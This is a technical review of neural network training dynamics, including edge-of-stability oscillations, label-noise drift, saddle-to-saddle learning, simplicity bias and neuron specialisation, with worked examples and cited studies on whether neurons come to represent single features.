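The two-weight model shows why training need not diverge. With η = 0.5, solutions with a curvature above 4 are unstable, so the error r grows near them. But a larger error makes the factor 1 − η²r² smaller, which brings the two weights closer together and lowers the curvature. Once the curvature drops below 4, the error can shrink again.

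Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built a general account on this feedback. Suppose the weights bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction u, at a distance x from their average position. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term changes sign with x and cancels out over a full bounce. The third does not, because x² is positive on both sides. It points towards higher sharpness, so descending the gradient lowers the sharpness. The average position then follows what they call a *central flow*:

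dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². Nobody has to fit σ² to the data, because only one value holds the sharpness at 2/η. When the loss gradient would no longer push the sharpness above the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. The full version allows oscillation in several directions at once.

On six small architectures, the central flow generally stayed close to the path of the real weights, while gradient flow drifted away. The modified loss of Barrett and Dherin was slightly more accurate than gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability, but failed once it did. The central flow is derived informally, though, covers only full-batch training, and loses accuracy at very large learning rates and in networks with ReLUs. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022)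 rigorously analyzed training on one simple function and explained why it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

The oscillations are often chaotic, but their average size is enough to predict the long-term path. Runs can therefore be sensitive to small details from one step to the next without ending in different places. With random batches, however, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower.

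None of these results establishes what the neurons represent. Cohen, Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives the strength of the sharpness penalty but not how it affects what a network learns.

### Drift caused by noisy labels

With squared loss, the gradient for one example is the error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. Once the error is zero on every example, every batch has a zero gradient and SGD stops, whichever solution it has reached. In the two-weight model, the factor 1 − η²r² goes to 1 as the error goes to zero, so the weights stop becoming more equal.

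Noisy labels keep the process going. If the target at every step is 1 plus a random error of +0.5 or −0.5, r never settles at zero. With η = 0.1, the difference a² − b² shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average, so it halves in fewer than 280 steps. The weights stay near the curve of solutions and drift along it until they are near (1, 1), the flattest point. This happens from any starting point on the same branch, so the noise gradually removes this part of the dependence on the initialisation.

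Examples that the network cannot fit have a similar effect, because their errors never vanish either. With the logistic loss, the gradients shrink as the fit improves but never reach zero, and the noise shrinks too.

Three papers analyze the general case. *Implicit Regularization for Deep Neural Networks Driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Like Process* (Blanc et al., 2020) showed that near zero error, label noise acts as a penalty on the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, summed over the training examples. For squared loss, this sum is proportional to the total curvature of the loss at a perfect fit. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved that SGD approaches a stationary point of the loss plus such a penalty, whose strength is proportional to the learning rate η and the variance of the noise, and inversely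 proportional to the batch size. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) followed the drift for on the order of 1/η² steps, the time it takes the weights to move a substantial distance.

The drift can also make a network rely on fewer inputs. In the diagonal network with effective weights w_i = u_i² and the single example x = (2, 1), y = 2, the squared length of the output's gradient is 16w1 + 4w2. Among the non-negative exact fits, this is smallest at (0, 2), where it equals 8, compared with 16 at (1, 0). Label noise therefore moves the network towards (0, 2), whereas very small initial weights led to (1, 0). Both solutions are sparse, but they rely on different inputs because the noise penalty is larger for weights on larger inputs.

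When all the inputs have a similar scale, the penalty is close to the ℓ1 norm. Li, Wang and Arora proved that, for a sparse problem, training with label noise finds a good solution from about as few examples as the ℓ1 solution needs, even when the initial weights are so large that plain gradient descent would stay in the lazy regime.

These results describe a narrow phase of training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that existing analyses of SGD's average path hold only in limits such as a vanishing learning rate, and only when the loss is already near zero. The drift is also slow, taking on the order of 1/η² steps, or a million at a learning rate of 0.001.

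### Neurons that vanish or merge

Noise can also pull all of a neuron's weights to zero or make two neurons identical. If all of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, its gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD leaves them at zero. Two neurons with identical weights also stay identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call sets of such states *invariant sets* and study when noise pulls the weights towards them.

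The pull comes from random growth compounding. Near zero, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight and vice versa, so each batch multiplies the neuron's size by some factor. Suppose half the batches multiply it by 1.5 and half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so a larger neuron would lower the loss. But one batch of each kind multiplies the neuron's size by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, the neuron in a typical run has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size, even though the average over all runs has grown about 130-fold, with nearly all of that growth coming from a few lucky runs.

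Whether a neuron collapses therefore depends on how strong the noise is relative to the slope of the loss, which pushes the neuron to grow. With enough noise, SGD can settle at a *saddle point*, where moving in some direction would still lower the loss. In the same way, noise can shrink the difference between two similar neurons until they merge. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found vanishing and redundant neurons in trained image classifiers. They also argued that a long early phase at a high learning rate improves generalisation by giving neurons more time to collapse.

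Collapse makes a network simpler, but it does not necessarily make the remaining neurons monosemantic. Two merged neurons can both represent the same mixture of features. Each vanished or duplicated neuron also leaves fewer directions for features, and the capacity account suggests that features share more when directions are scarce. Losing some neurons may not matter if the network had many more than it needed.

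### Large steps and sparse features

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) argued that a large learning rate keeps the errors from vanishing on clean data, much as label noise does. The weights jump from one side of a valley to the other, the loss levels off well above zero, and the persistent errors drive a slow drift in the remaining directions. Lowering the learning rate later lets the network fit the data.

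"SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features" measures sparsity as the average share of a layer's neurons with non-zero activations, counting neurons as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. A layer in which every neuron is distinct and always active scores 100 per cent, and lower scores mean sparser features. Image classifiers that trained for longer at a large learning rate before it was lowered ended with sparser features. Training used no explicit penalty, so the learning-rate schedule was responsible.

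A low score does not show that neurons are clean. Take the earlier network with two hidden neurons and two training examples. In its first solution, each neuron responded to one example. In its second, one neuron responded to both examples and the other to neither. Both solutions score 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two neurons is active on each example. Counting the neurons that are ever active makes the second solution look sparser, since it uses one neuron and the first uses two.

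Flatness doesn't distinguish the two solutions either. Suppose each neuron also has a trainable output weight c, and the network should output 1 on both examples. Each input has a squared length of 5, so an active neuron with activation h adds h² + 5c² to the squared length of the output's gradient. If only one neuron is active, hc must equal 1, so the smallest possible value is 2√5, or about 4.47. Both solutions reach that minimum on both examples, so the label-noise penalty doesn't favor the clean one. The clean solution does, however, have a larger margin.

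A neuron can also be active on one input in a hundred and respond to two unrelated features, each present in one input in two hundred. Testing for monosemantic neurons requires knowing which features activate each neuron, and an activity count doesn't show this. Toy networks with known features can be used to test the learning rate's effect directly, and training without batch noise can show how much the noise matters.

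### Transformers and language models

The evidence from language models is strongest for the edge of stability. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed it in a small transformer trained on WikiText-2, a language-modelling dataset, though that transformer did not follow gradient flow closely even before it reached the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested their central flows on a transformer and on Mamba, another kind of sequence model, but the task was sorting synthetic sequences, because simulating the flow takes too much computation for large networks. They report that others have seen the same oscillations on ImageNet and machine translation, with no noticeable differences from small experiments. They expect their approximation to hold at larger scales.

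Language models nearly always train with Adam or another adaptive optimiser, for which the threshold takes a different form. The central flow for RMSProp shows that the oscillations steer the weights towards regions of low curvature, where the optimiser can take larger steps. This analysis again uses the full-batch gradient, and Cohen and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers could behave quite differently with random batches.

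The batch-averaged penalty is harder to apply to language models. Smith and colleagues tested it on small image datasets over hundreds or thousands of passes. A language model may train on most of its text only once, and a pass of 100,000 batches at a learning rate of 0.001 makes ηm equal to 100, far outside the range the proof covers. Beneventano raised a related objection in his lecture. His analysis assumes a finite dataset, but SGD on large models is now essentially *online*, meaning that it keeps drawing new data. He suggested that the analysis matters most when the dataset is small.

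The theory of label noise only partly fits language modelling. The noise lasts for the whole run, as the theory requires, because no network can predict every continuation of a text. But the theorems describe drift among solutions with nearly zero loss, which a language model never reaches. The experiments on stochastic collapse and sparse features used image classifiers, and they measured redundancy and activity rather than the number of features per neuron.

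## Solved models: which features are learned first

The theorems so far mostly describe where training ends. For a few simple networks, theorists have also worked out how training gets there, including the order in which the network learns features. These networks start from small weights, so they belong to the rich regime.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of linear networks with hidden layers. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with strength s. If the components start out separate, each trains like the product of two weights in the previous section, with s as the target instead of 1.

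If the two weights u and v start small and equal, gradient flow raises u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv), so the product a = uv follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is tiny. It speeds up as a rises and stops when a reaches s. From a starting value a₀, the component is half learned at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.0001, this time is about 1.3 for a component of strength 4 and 4.6 for one of strength 1.

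The rises are short. The stronger component goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size between times 1.05 and 1.60, and the weaker one does so between 3.5 and 5.7. Very little changes between the two rises. Starting from 0.00000001 instead delays the half-way times to 2.5 and 9.2 but leaves the length of each rise unchanged, so a smaller starting value makes the steps look sharper.

The hidden layer causes this staging. Without it, each component follows da/dt = s − a, so both are half learned at time 0.69.

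In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers applied the solution to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The split between animals and plants explains more of the data than the split between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. The network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while and then falls, because the network learns that salmon are like canaries before it learns how they differ.

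This solution assumes small random starting weights, a small learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It predicts when the network learns to tell animals from plants, but not whether any single neuron represents the difference, because it determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation.

### From saddle to saddle

With components of strength 4 and 1, the loss starts at 8.5, drops to 0.5 when the network learns the stronger component, and drops to 0 when it learns the weaker one. Before each drop, the loss plateaus because the weights are close to a saddle point, so the gradient is almost zero even though growing a missing component would lower the loss. At the first saddle point the network outputs zero, and at the second it has fully learned the strong component but none of the weak one.

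In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that a deep linear network trained from very small weights always moves from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising at each one. Their theorem covers only the path between the first two saddles, and numerical experiments support the rest.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended the account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if the network can express it with few hidden units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text). During training, the network passes through solutions that need more and more units.

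### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turned this picture into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in two-layer networks. The paper calls neurons near zero *dormant* and the others *active*.

1. All neurons start dormant. None of them affects the output noticeably, so they don't influence each other. Each one turns towards the direction of its weights that best matches the remaining error. The measure of the match, called the *utility*, is the average product of the neuron's output and the error.
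2. A dormant neuron also grows, at a rate that depends on its utility, but its size changes much more slowly than its direction. The first neuron to reach size 1 becomes active.
3. The active neurons jointly adjust until they can't lower the loss any further. This produces the sudden drop. An active neuron can shrink back to zero in this step and become dormant again.
4. The remaining error is now different, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron. They continue from the directions and sizes they had, and the cycle repeats until there are no dormant neurons left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

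The next dormant neuron to activate is the first whose accumulated utility reaches its threshold, which depends on the neuron's starting size. In networks where the utility is quadratic in the neuron's weights, the threshold is the negative logarithm of the starting size. Where the utility is cubic, the threshold is one less than the reciprocal of the starting size, so starting out larger is a much greater advantage than in the quadratic case.

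For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches gradient flow as the initial weights shrink to zero. There is no general proof yet, and the procedure covers only two-layer networks. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice don't always show visible steps. Many small transitions could add up to a smooth curve, but this is still a hypothesis.

### A worked case: modular addition

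The most detailed example is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number by cyclically shifting a fixed list of p values by that many places. The correct output is the same list shifted by a + b places.

In their run, p was 20 and the list was the sum of three cosine waves. The waves completed 1, 3 and 5 cycles and had Fourier coefficients (a measure of each wave's size) of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 hidden neurons, each of which squared a weighted sum of its inputs.

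A dormant neuron's utility is highest when all its weights follow a cosine at the frequency with the largest coefficient. The utility has no other local maxima, so nearly every dormant neuron turns towards that frequency at first. Once a group of neurons has fitted that frequency, it drops out of the utility, which otherwise keeps its form, and the remaining neurons turn towards the frequency with the next largest coefficient. The later section on modular addition covers why a neuron ends with a single frequency.

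The loss formula predicts plateaus at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. The waiting times differ far more than the coefficients, because the highest possible utility grows with the cube of the coefficient. If all neurons start at the same size, the lower bounds on the time to learn the second and third waves are 8 and 64 times the bound for the first. In the actual run, gradient descent followed the predicted sequence closely and ended with the neurons grouped by frequency.

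The analysis needs several simplifications. It assumes that the neurons for one frequency become active together, although the general procedure activates them one by one, and the time bounds assume that neurons align instantly. The network trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, so the run does not test generalisation to unseen pairs.

### How an early feature can suppress a later one

In both worked cases, the components don't overlap, so each accounts for a part of the error that the others can't. Learning one feature therefore leaves the gradient for the others unchanged, and the late features are still learned.

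When several features predict the same thing, learning one reduces the gradient for the others. In the diagonal network with small starting weights, for example, the faster-growing weight removed the error before the other exceeded 0.010. In a classifier with the logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin (the output multiplied by the correct label, ±1). This weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once an early feature has raised m to 5. Any other feature in that example then receives about 1/75 of the gradient it would have received from it at the start.

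*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, in a model where the more frequent of two features slows the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network in the lazy regime, trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on squared weights.

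The theorem describes where training ends, and that endpoint doesn't depend on which feature was learned first. With the features fixed and a penalty on the weights, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. Starvation in this sense is a strong bias without path-dependence. In ordinary networks, an early feature may plausibly block a later one, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

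Their simplest experiment used two-dimensional points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal dimension. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding common regularisers did not bring the curved boundary back.

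As a remedy, they penalised large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps examples from dropping out of the gradient. They tested this on two datasets with a misleading shortcut:

- **Coloured digits.** The colour of a digit matched its label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7 per cent on the test and the output penalty 68.4 per cent, against 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey digits.
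- **Hair colour in celebrity photographs.** Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 40.35 to 83.24 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.61 to 91.64 per cent.

The digit result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them, and colour was the better predictor in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test data, and say the numbers should serve only as a probe. The experiment does show that the network could learn both features. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the two networks scored the same 9.4 per cent, so the penalised network had also learned the colour, though its predictions from colour were less confident.

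### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple solutions even when more complex ones fit as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data using that feature. In a linear feature, one class lies to the left and the other to the right. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate across five intervals.

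Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples and measured how well the output still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature and 1.0 when they shuffled all the others. The result was the same with 249 five-slab features and 2,000 hidden neurons. Yet the same networks learned the five-slab features perfectly when the linear feature was removed.

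Image classifiers behaved the same way. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, and four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes.

The bias can also make the network less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while the seven-slab features were always right. The networks still used the linear feature and scored about 95 per cent on the test, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which suggests that they memorised many of the ambiguous examples. That would have left little training error from which to learn the slabs.

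These results don't contradict the margin theorems. A network that used all the features would have a much larger margin, but the theorems don't guarantee that a nonlinear network reaches the largest margin. Shah and colleagues proved for a simplified dataset that a network with one hidden layer reaches a low test error after a few steps, with its weights almost entirely on the linear feature.

Later work found similar behaviour in less artificial settings. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained on two real image datasets depend on only a low-dimensional projection of their inputs. Combining the first model with a second one trained on what the first had ignored improved robustness to noise, so the neglected features were useful. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proved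 that a few prominent neurons can come to govern a network's behaviour, and that simplicity bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero.

### Deeper networks and more data

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other. This is a bias towards low rank, but the guaranteed factor is modest, reaching only 2 at the sixteenth layer.

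Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. The duration depends on the number of layers, r, that start at a small scale ε. It grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2 and like 1/ε^(r−2) when r ≥ 3. At ε = 0.01, these scaling factors are about 4.6 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four.

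They also found that a network with a single output can learn several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the target and the input data fix in advance. This happens because the network is almost linear when its weights are near zero, and a linear function with one output has only one component to learn. Their theory covers only this first escape, so the features may still separate later.

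The same reasoning suggests why networks learn a linear feature in preference to slabs. If the two outer intervals of a three-slab feature are equally common, the feature has no linear correlation with the label, so it contributes nothing while the network is still almost linear. Shah and colleagues used ReLU networks and other losses, so this is only a likely explanation.

More training data can weaken simplicity bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. Suppose a simple feature leaves 10 per cent of the labels undetermined, each needing one extra bit, and a complex feature predicts every label but takes 2,000 more bits to describe. The complex feature gives a shorter total description above 20,000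 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, following the same path as an ideal compressor. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore depend on the amount of data, at least when the simple feature is imperfect. If the simple feature predicts every label, as in Shah and colleagues' first dataset, extra examples give the complex features no such advantage.

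### Order set by the data and order set by chance

If the data determine the order in which a network learns features, separate runs follow the same order, so learning features one at a time doesn't by itself make training path-dependent. Shah and colleagues found that independently trained networks all relied on the simplest feature in their datasets, so combining several networks did not remove the bias toward it. Essentially the same small change to that feature made fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks misclassify.

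The linear model shows how large a difference in strength has to be for this to happen. If a component of strength 4 starts at 0.0001, one of strength 1 has to start at about 0.066, which is 660 times higher, to be half learned at the same time. If the strengths are 1.05 and 1, the weaker component only needs to start 1.5 times higher, and random starting weights can easily differ by that much. Smaller starting weights make the data matter more. If the component of strength 1.05 starts at 0.00000001 instead, the weaker one has to start about 2.3 times higher.

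In modular addition, the gap between the frequencies' coefficients depends on how the numbers are encoded. In the run with three waves, the cubed coefficients differ by factors of 8, so the order of learning is unlikely to change. Many other studies encode each number as a single 1 in a list of zeros. This gives all frequencies the same coefficient, so the starting weights determine which are learned first.

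Training runs with different random starting weights can learn the same features in the same order but place them in different units. In a simplified transformer that Kunin and colleagues analysed, the heads learn the principal components of the input data one after another. The data determine the order, and the starting weights determine which head learns each component.

Ties matter most when the features overlap, because one of them may never be learned. Suppose two inputs always equal 1, the target is 1, and the output is u₁² + u₂². If u₁ starts at 0.010 and u₂ at 0.012, their ratio stays fixed during training, and the inputs finally contribute 41 and 59 per cent of the output. With an extra layer, the output is u₁³ + u₂³ and the difference 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays fixed instead, so the second input contributes 99.98 per cent. Swapping the two starting values would make the network rely on the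 first input, with the same data and final loss.

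## Solved models: when neurons specialise and when they share

One neuron may learn a component of a task alone, several neurons may each learn part of it, or one neuron may serve several components. The order in which the network learns the components does not determine which of these happens, but a few solved models predict it from how fast the neurons learn. Neurons that feed the same output learn from the same error, so those that reduce it first leave the others little to learn.

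### Training as a race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, described training as a race between *pathways*, the routes information can take from the input through the hidden units to the output. They studied *gated linear networks*, in which gates switch units or connections on and off for each input. The computation along an open pathway is linear, but different inputs can open different pathways, so the network can compute a nonlinear function. The researchers set the gates in advance, and training adjusts only the weights.

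Each pathway learns like a linear network trained only on the examples for which the pathway is open. Its weights learn faster when input and output are strongly correlated on those examples, as in the last section, and when more pathways share them, because each pathway contributes to the gradient.

Saxe and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in a network with seven input domains and seven output domains, connected through a shared middle layer. They paired each input domain with four output domains in training, which covered 28 of the 49 possible combinations. Each domain's first-layer weights belonged to 4 trained pathways, while the middle layer belonged to all 28. The middle layer learned faster, and its singular values changed √7, or about 2.6, times as much as those of the outer layers. The network also gave the right outputs for the 21 untrained combinations, because it had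 learned the same internal representation for every domain. Saxe and colleagues call this an implicit bias towards shared representations. But the gates in this example already routed every domain through the same layer, so the result does not show that an ordinary network would find that arrangement.

### Two neurons and one component

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the race to a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output. The task has a single component of strength s. Each neuron forms one pathway, with a vector w of incoming weights and one outgoing weight h. The network is *specialised* if one neuron accounts for the whole component and the other stays inactive.

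Suppose the incoming weights already point in the direction the task requires, so that only their length a changes. Suppose also that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. A single neuron then trains like the product of two weights in the earlier sections, with s as the target, so gradient flow never changes h² − a². This difference is the neuron's *imbalance*, λ = h² − wwᵀ, where wwᵀ is the squared length of the incoming weights. The neuron's contribution to the output, ω = ha, follows

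dω/dt = √(λ² + 4ω²) (s − ω).

The solution approaches its final value at the rate k = √(4s² + λ²). For s = 1, the rate is 2 for a balanced neuron (λ = 0) and about 3.6 for a neuron with λ = 3.

The difference at the start of training is much larger than you would expect from these rates. A balanced neuron with both weights at 0.01 has a contribution of 0.0001, which initially grows at a speed of 0.0002. A neuron with the same incoming weight and λ = 3 has an outgoing weight of about 1.73, and its contribution initially grows at a speed of about 2.95, almost 15,000 times faster.

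Jarvis and colleagues compare neurons' *escaping times*, when a neuron's contribution first exceeds a small threshold, and *hitting times*, when it comes within that threshold of its final value. When each neuron trains alone, with a threshold of 0.01, the imbalanced neuron has a hitting time of about 1.35 and the balanced neuron has an escaping time of about 2.31. When they train together, the imbalanced neuron removes nearly all the error before the balanced one has begun to learn. With almost no error left, there is almost no gradient, so the balanced neuron never escapes and ends up supplying less than 0.02 per cent of the output.

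The outcome depends on how the two neurons' imbalances compare. If both neurons start with λ = 3 and the same incoming weights, each supplies half of the output. With imbalances of 3 and 1, they supply about 75 and 25 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues likewise found that raising the faster neuron's imbalance leads to specialisation and raising the slower neuron's counteracts it.

This kind of specialisation comes entirely from the starting weights. Rotating the hidden layer of the first example by 45 degrees gives both neurons an outgoing weight of about 1.2. The rotated network computes the same function as the original at every step of training, but each neuron now supplies about half of the output. The task has only one component, so neither version has a neuron that mixes features. The model therefore explains when several neurons duplicate a feature, but not when one neuron combines several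 features.

### Nonlinear students and autoencoders

Theorists often study specialisation by training one network, the *student*, to reproduce the labels that a fixed network, the *teacher*, gives to random inputs. Because they know the teacher's neurons, they can check whether each student neuron has matched one of them. In 2019, Goldt and colleagues found that students with S-shaped (sigmoidal) activation functions specialise, but ReLU students do not.

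Jarvis and colleagues reversed this result by changing the starting weights, so that a ReLU student specialised and a sigmoidal student did not. They then varied the starting weights of two-neuron students learning from a one-neuron teacher. For both activation functions, the asymmetry between the two outgoing weights had the strongest effect on specialisation, though the overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered. The activation function alone therefore does not determine the outcome. But the reversal used carefully chosen starting weights, so it does not show how often ordinary random weights would produce either result.

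Specialisation can affect later learning even if it doesn't affect the loss on the first task. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on a second task with *elastic weight consolidation*, a method that penalises changes to weights that were important for the first. A specialised student could keep its active neuron fixed and use the spare one, and with a suitable penalty it did well on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, both neurons were equally important, so a strong penalty prevented new learning and a weak one let it forget the first task.

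Jarvis and colleagues also tested the effect of imbalance in a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. The images were simple 3D scenes that varied in known factors such as shape and colour. They multiplied the usual starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain g, and those of its last layer by 1/g, so a gain below 1 made the outgoing weights relatively large. They tried gains from 0.3 to 3, with four seeds each. Lower gains gave higher *disentanglement* scores, which measure whether each compressed number predicts only one factor, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. In their illustrations, changing one number altered a single factor at a gain of 0.3 and several factors at a gain of 2.

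This result is more directly relevant to mixed features than the two-neuron model is, but Jarvis and colleagues call it preliminary. It covers one dataset and one type of architecture, and the gain changes the whole encoder rather than the imbalance of one neuron.

In a further test, they trained autoencoders with 2,048 hidden neurons on the 16-number codes that another network had produced for handwritten digits. Without any penalty on activity, neurons responded to far fewer digits when the decoder weights started out larger relative to the encoder weights. With the usual sparsity penalty, the starting imbalance made no difference, so an explicit penalty can override this implicit bias. A neuron that responds to few digits may still mix unrelated features, a caveat that also applies to the activity counts in the section on large steps.

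### ReLU networks as gated linear networks

A ReLU neuron behaves like a linear neuron with a gate that opens when its input is positive. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to represent a ReLU network as a gated linear network that produces the same output at every moment of training. Such an equivalent always exists, because one can copy the ReLU network's gates neuron by neuron. It simplifies the analysis only if many neurons share a gating pattern, so that a few pathways can replace them.

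Their first example is a version of XOR, a classification problem that no straight boundary can solve. They added a third coordinate whose size is Δ:

- (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ) have the target 1.
- (1, 1, −Δ) and (−1, −1, −Δ) have the target −1.

The third coordinate alone separates the classes for any Δ above zero, and the linear margin is 2Δ. One gated network has two pathways, each shared by the two examples of a class, and the other has four, one per example.

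In the shared pathway for the target 1, the first two coordinates cancel out, which leaves a correlation of strength Δ/2. A pathway for a single example keeps all three coordinates, with strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. At Δ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.25 for the shared pathway and 0.375 for the separate one. At Δ = 1, they are 0.5 and about 0.43. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength, so separate pathways learn faster when Δ is below √(2/3), or about 0.82, and shared pathways learn faster above it.

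Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons from very small weights and found that these networks followed the faster of the two gated networks. Below the switch, the ReLU networks learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one was available. So the preference for linear features described in the last section does not always hold, because a weak linear feature can be slower to learn than a nonlinear solution.

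The switch occurs at Δ = √(2/3), where the two examples with target 1 are exactly 120 degrees apart. Two inputs of equal length with the same target give a stronger correlation together than separately if the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. In the earlier classifier with two hidden neurons, the examples (2, 1) and (−2, 1) are about 127 degrees apart, so one neuron per example is slightly faster as well as giving the larger margin.

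### Why shared neurons win in the context task

The second task in *Make Haste Slowly* requires a network to list an object's properties in a given context. The input specifies one of eight objects and one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in all contexts, and each context also has properties that should appear only there. The trained network did not have separate neurons for each context, although a designer might build it that way.

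The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with four pathways. One pathway was active on every input and learned the part of the task that a linear network can learn. Each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts, and no neuron was specific to one context.

These pathways can still produce context-specific outputs because their errors cancel. Suppose a property should appear only in context 1, and the common pathway outputs the property's average over the three contexts, 1/3. The pathway for contexts 1 and 2 adds 1/3, as does the pathway for contexts 1 and 3. The pathway for contexts 2 and 3 subtracts 2/3. The total is 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two.

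Jarvis and colleagues call this *structured mixed selectivity*. The neurons respond in several contexts, but they form a few orderly groups that the network reuses. Whether they count as polysemantic depends on the choice of features, which is the problem of definition from the background section. A neuron that is active in contexts 1 and 2 mixes two features if each context is a feature, but represents one if "not context 3" counts as a feature.

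Jarvis and colleagues argue that the network develops this arrangement because it lowers the loss fastest. Their argument has three steps.

1. They limit the possible gates. In a network with one hidden layer, no neuron can be active for object 1 in context 1 and object 2 in context 2 but inactive when the objects are swapped. The neuron's input is the sum of an object weight and a context weight, so both pairs of cases have the same total input. One pair cannot have two positive values while the other has none. The useful options that remain are gates based on context and gates that select a single example.
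2. They compare learning speeds. Removing an input or an output from a pathway can never increase its strongest correlation. Removing an example also slows the common pathway, because all the inputs and targets are zero or positive and the examples therefore reinforce each other. The common pathway is the fastest one available.
3. They compare pathways active in one context with pathways active in two. Here they rely on simulation rather than proof. The two-context version learned faster and matched the ReLU network's loss curve. When all six possible context pathways trained together, the three single-context ones stayed inactive.

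The evidence is strong for this task, though the last step does not establish a general preference for sharing. With four and five contexts, the matching gated network again had one common pathway, and each of the others was active in all contexts but one. The fraction of contexts in which a context pathway was active therefore rose from two thirds with three contexts to four fifths with five, but the pathways still had a regular relation to the contexts.

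Adding a second hidden layer increased sharing in another way. Every neuron in the first layer was active on every input, so that layer acted as a linear layer shared by all contexts. The second layer could have used more complicated gates, but its context pathways were again active in two out of three contexts.

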